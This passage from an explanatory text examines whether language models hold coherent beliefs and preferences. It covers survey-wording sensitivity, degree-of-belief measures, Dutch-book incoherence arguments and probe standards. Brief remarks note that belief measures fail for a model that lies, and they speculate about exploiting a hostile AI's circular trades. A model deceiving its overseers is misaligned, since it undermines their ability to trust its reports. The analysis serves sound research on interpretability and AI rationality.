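Khan and colleagues gave GPT-4o and four other leading models 180 questions from international opinion surveys. They reversed the order of the possible answers, or asked for the number of an answer instead of its text. On a scale from 0 to 1, these changes often moved a model's average answer by more than 0.114, the standard deviation between the countries in the survey.

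They also had models judge cover letters that GPT-4o had rewritten to express opposite cultural values, such as individualism and collectivism. Asking for reasons before the rating changed the results significantly on three of six cultural dimensions. Asking the model to answer as a hiring manager, a job applicant or a career coach also did so on three dimensions, with only one dimension in common.

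These results are compatible. A correlation across hundreds of outcomes can stay high while answers to close questions flip, because the asteroid stays at the bottom and the cure for a disease stays near the top. It can also stay high if every answer moves in the same direction. Mazeika and colleagues' rewordings kept the choice between two options, whereas the option of declining to choose changed GPT-4o's answers about countries. GPT-4o therefore seems fairly stable in its broad likes and dislikes but not in its finer rankings.

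People's survey answers also depend on wording, and Khan and colleagues borrowed many of the variations they tested from research on people. So sensitivity to wording can't by itself show that a model has no attitudes. The effects of assigning different roles give some support to the idea that a model plays several characters, but a four-point scale isn't an obvious cue to switch characters. Models also play assigned roles badly. When Khan and colleagues told models to answer as people from a particular country, the models' answers were further from real people's answers than the answers of different nationalities were from one another.

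All these experiments used models released by early 2025. Developers have since replaced them with much more capable ones, so we can't assume the figures still hold.

### Whether a model ought to be coherent

A model that gives conflicting answers may be irrational, or, like a toaster, it may not be capable of irrationality. Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024), in *Are Language Models Rational?*, argue that which is true depends on how developers trained the model.

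Hofweber and colleagues start from the idea that a belief is defective if it is false. If you wrongly believe that you are the head chef at a French restaurant, your belief is defective, but imagining it isn't defective just because it's false. In pre-training, the first stage of training, a language model learns only to predict how text continues. Its internal states work as they should if they help it predict, whether or not they are true. Hofweber and colleagues conclude that a merely pre-trained model has no beliefs, even if it represents the world. Such a model isn't required to be coherent either, since people on the internet contradict one another and a faithful model of what they write would do the same.

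Most models that people use have had further training, in which, for example, human raters reward good answers. Hofweber and colleagues argue that if the raters reward truth, the model's internal states can acquire the function of being true and so become beliefs. Connecting the model to a camera, or training it on text chosen for its truthfulness, might have the same effect. Because the world contains no contradictions, beliefs whose function is to be true ought to be consistent.

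Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, reject sceptics' similar inference that a system trained to predict text can't know anything. Evolution selected for leaving descendants rather than for believing truths, yet humans came to track the truth because it helped them survive and reproduce. A model might also track the truth because this helps it predict text. Hofweber and colleagues could reply that a false state in such a model still wouldn't be a *mistake* if the prediction was good. That may be right, but an interpreter mainly wants to know whether the model tracks the truth, rather than whether it is supposed to.

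To measure how strongly a model believes a claim, Hofweber and colleagues propose asking "Is it the case that *p*?" and reading off the probabilities that the model gives to different replies:

degree of belief in p = P(agree) / (P(agree) + P(disagree))

Suppose a model gives 60% probability to "yes", 10% to other ways of agreeing, 10% to ways of disagreeing, and 20% to evasions such as "As an AI language model". If we ignore the evasions, its degree of belief is 0.7/0.8, or 87.5%.

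Degrees of belief measured in this way can be incoherent, such as 70% for rain and 40% for no rain. To explain why this is a fault in a model that aims at truth, Hofweber and colleagues use a theorem that the philosopher James Joyce published in 1998. We score each degree of belief by its squared distance from the truth, counting a true claim as 1 and a false one as 0, and add up the scores. The incoherent pair scores 0.25 if it rains and 0.85 if it doesn't. A coherent pair, 65% and 35%, scores 0.245 and 0.845, so it is closer to the truth whether or not it rains. Joyce proved that every incoherent set of degrees of belief has a coherent alternative that is closer to the truth in every possible case.

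The proposal gives an interpreter a number for only one wording. If "Would you say that *p*?" yields 60% instead of 87.5%, she needs a reason to treat one of the two as the model's real degree of belief. Hofweber and colleagues acknowledge that the method also fails for a model that lies.

They also point out that when a model with both kinds of training contradicts itself, it may be failing to be rational, or it may be accurately reproducing its inconsistent training text. To distinguish the two, they suggest training models on artificial text whose consistency the experimenters control. In their related experiments, a model's probabilities tracked how incoherent its training text was.

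### Can a next-word predictor be coherent?

Goldstein argues in *LLMs Can Never Be Ideally Rational* that the incoherence of language models has a more basic cause than their training text. Choosing the most probable answer to a question about value or likelihood differs from working out the value or likelihood, and Goldstein thinks this difference makes incoherence unavoidable.

Suppose we ask a model how likely two horses, Ajax and Bella, are to win a race that only one horse can win. The model spreads its probability over three views of the race:

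| Probability the model gives this view | Ajax wins | Bella wins | Either wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 30% | 40% | 70% |
| 30% | 10% | 20% | 30% |
| 30% | 20% | 10% | 30% |

Each view is coherent. But if we ask each question in a separate conversation, and the model always gives its most probable answer, it will answer 30% for Ajax, 40% for Bella, and 30% for either horse winning. The last answer is 30% because two of the views, with a combined probability of 60%, give that figure.

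We can then sell the model a $100 bet on Ajax for $30 and one on Bella for $40, and buy a $100 bet on either horse from it for $30. The model loses $40 whichever horse wins, because the payouts cancel. A person unsure which view was right would instead average them, giving coherent probabilities of 21% for Ajax, 25% for Bella and 46% for either.

Preferences can be incoherent in the same way. Suppose a model answers according to the ranking home > Rome > mountains with a probability of 40%, and according to Rome > mountains > home, mountains > home > Rome, and mountains > Rome > home with a probability of 20% each. It will then choose home over Rome, Rome over mountains, and mountains over home, each with a probability of 60%. Unlike Maurice's circular preferences, these have no reason behind them. Voters in an election can produce the same circle even though each of them has a consistent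 ranking.

Real models often pick an answer at random in proportion to its probability, which makes them even less consistent. A model that picks randomly between two different rankings can end up with circular preferences, such as preferring A to B, B to C, and C to A.

Goldstein assumes that the model's probabilities for different sentences fit together, so that its probabilities for "A or B" reflect those for A and B, and that the model is sufficiently uncertain. If one ranking has more than half the probability, a model that always gives its most probable answer will follow that ranking, so no circle can arise.

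Goldstein defends the second assumption on the grounds that training discourages extreme predictions and that text on any subject can continue in several ways. But on the five-point scale GPT-4o gave the same answer all 330 times, at a setting that allows less probable answers. Models can therefore assign nearly all the probability to one answer about some preferences. The title's "never" is too strong, though models will be incoherent under the conditions Goldstein identifies, which may be common.

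### Ideal rationality, or any beliefs at all?

Goldstein also asks whether this incoherence prevents language models from having beliefs and desires. On very strict theories, it does, because no set of utilities can represent circular preferences. Goldstein rejects these theories as too demanding, since people probably have some circular preferences as well.

The remaining argument is that human and model lapses have different explanations. We can explain a person's lapses as noise, or as biases that distort an underlying attempt to get what she wants. Goldstein says that a language model just follows its probabilities, and that we can explain everything it says by citing them, without mentioning beliefs or desires.

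This doesn't seem to settle the matter. We could also explain everything a person says by citing her neurons, and Dennett's Martian could predict the wine's arrival from physics alone. A lower-level explanation doesn't show that the higher-level one is false or useless. We need to know why the model gives an answer the probability it does, and beliefs and desires might be part of a good explanation.

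Suppose an agent fits the model of noisy rationality from the discussion of robots, with β = 1, and values three options at 2, 1 and 0. Its values are definite and never change, but if it chooses once between each pair, its choices will form a cycle about 13% of the time. Someone who observed enough of its choices could still work out its values almost exactly. Goldstein mentions this way of modelling language models but leaves it for further research.

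Goldstein's argument is therefore a stronger objection to the claim that models are ideally rational, which people aren't either, than to the claim that they have beliefs and desires. How incoherent a believer can be remains an empirical question, and partly a question about what "belief" means. Goldstein suggests measuring how often models behave incoherently, and says that matching the human rate might be enough for them to count as having beliefs and desires in the ordinary sense.

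The argument also applies mainly to separate conversations. Within one conversation, the model's earlier answers of 30% for Ajax and 40% for Bella are in its context, so it can answer 70% for "Ajax or Bella". Goldstein therefore distinguishes the agent of the model from the agent of the context, which exists only while a conversation lasts. This fits the idea that a model plays several characters. An experimenter could test it by asking all her questions in one conversation, then spreading them across many. If the answers fit together only within the single conversation, she should attribute the attitudes to the character that conversation produced. But she would have to rule out that the model was merely copying its earlier answers, perhaps by asking about consequences it hadn't yet mentioned.

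### Looking inside the network

Researchers can inspect everything that happens inside a language model, which they can't do with a person. Herrmann and Levinstein therefore recommend looking for beliefs in a model's internal activity. Researchers usually do this with a probe, a small separate program that uses some of that activity to predict whether the model is treating a sentence as true.

A probe could help us choose between the interpretations in the table. If a model's answers about penguins changed with the wording but the probe's output stayed the same, that would suggest that the belief is stable and the way of asking is bad. If both changed together, the belief might be unstable. But first we would have to know that the probe was measuring a belief. Herrmann and Levinstein set four standards for this, and a representation can meet each one more or less fully.

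**Accuracy** requires the representation to be mostly correct about matters where we would expect the model to have true beliefs. It resembles Davidson's charity about simple observations, and it isn't enough by itself. One set of probes seemed accurate on sentences without negations, such as "Paris is the capital of France". When Herrmann and Levinstein added sentences such as "Paris is not the capital of France", accuracy on a set of common facts fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60%, about what guessing would achieve, so the probes had not been detecting belief.

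**Coherence** requires the representation to respect logic and probability, and to give the same result for sentences that mean the same thing, such as "the cup is to the right of the dog" and "the dog is to the left of the cup". Researchers can test this even on questions nobody can answer, such as whether the number of stars in the Milky Way is odd or even, because exactly one of the two must be true. But coherence isn't enough to identify what the model believes, since a representation of what most Westerners believe might pass nearly as well. Interpreters face the same problem with Sally's tomato, where excluding clashes still leaves too many candidates.

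**Uniformity** requires the same method of reading to work on different subjects, so that a probe trained on statements about cities also works on statements about numbers. Herrmann and Levinstein report weak evidence against it, since the activity that marks truth seems to differ even between positive and negative statements about cities. They describe this standard as a practical one. A model could track truth differently for each subject, but we would then have no general method for finding out what it believed.

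**Use** requires the model to rely on the representation when it produces its answers. To test this, researchers alter the model's internal activity and check whether its answers change. For example, they might shift its representation of "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards false, then ask it what to take out in the rain. If the model recommended an umbrella before the change and a newspaper after it, it was probably using that representation as a belief.

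Of the four standards, use best separates a model's own beliefs from its information about other people's beliefs. But the test depends on what the model is trying to do. An honest model and a deceptive one would both do better with true beliefs, but they would say different things. In the umbrella case, we have to assume that the model is trying to help. As with Alice's poker hand, inferring a belief from a model's internal workings requires an assumption about what the belief is for.

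Goldstein thinks that internal representations won't show that language models have beliefs, because the models' outputs come from probabilities without any contribution from desire. But Goldstein concedes that a network could in principle calculate something like expected value before it produces those probabilities. Mazeika and colleagues offer some relevant evidence. They trained probes to predict a model's utilities from its internal activity, and in larger models the probes did almost as well as the utilities fitted directly to the answers.

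This shows that the larger models contain information about how they will rank outcomes, but not that they use it to choose. The probes could be detecting how good most people would consider an outcome, which would predict the same choices if the model usually answers as most people would. To adapt the umbrella test, researchers could alter the apparent utility of the car and see whether the model changes both its own choice and its advice to someone who has said that she hates driving. If both change, the researchers have probably altered a general idea of how good cars are, rather than the model's own preference.

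### Who loses when a model trades in a circle?

A coherence argument must show that an agent loses by its own standards, but with a language model it is unclear what the agent is. Suppose a model accepts one trade in each of three conversations, and together the trades cost its owner £3 and change nothing else. If the attitudes belong to the underlying model, it may have wasted the money. If each conversation has its own character, each character made a trade it preferred and lost nothing. The owner loses £3 in either case, so the loss alone does not show that any one agent is incoherent.

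Goldstein suggests that people could use such trades to drain the resources of a hostile AI. This might work on a system that kept no record of its trades, but one that did could notice the pattern and stop. A system capable of managing large resources would probably keep such a record.

The rise in coherence that Mazeika and colleagues observed fits what coherence arguments predict, but it may have other causes. Nobody has shown that these models became more consistent because circular preferences had left them worse off. They may have learned more about which outcomes people prefer, or had more training in playing a steady character. The models' preferences also became more alike as the models became more capable, and Mazeika and colleagues suspect the reason is that the models learned from much the same text. If that is the cause, we can't expect this trend to continue when models learn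 from something else.

An engineer who wants to know whether a coherence argument applies to a system could give the system a long task with a budget and let it choose how to spend what is left over. If it keeps spending on the same thing in different conversations, however that thing is described, and gives up something useful to get it, she has evidence of a preference that affects what the system does. Answers of "A" or "B" don't provide that evidence, even if they fit a curve closely. She can then test whether the system would spend part of its budget on a series of trades that leaves it with what it had at the start.
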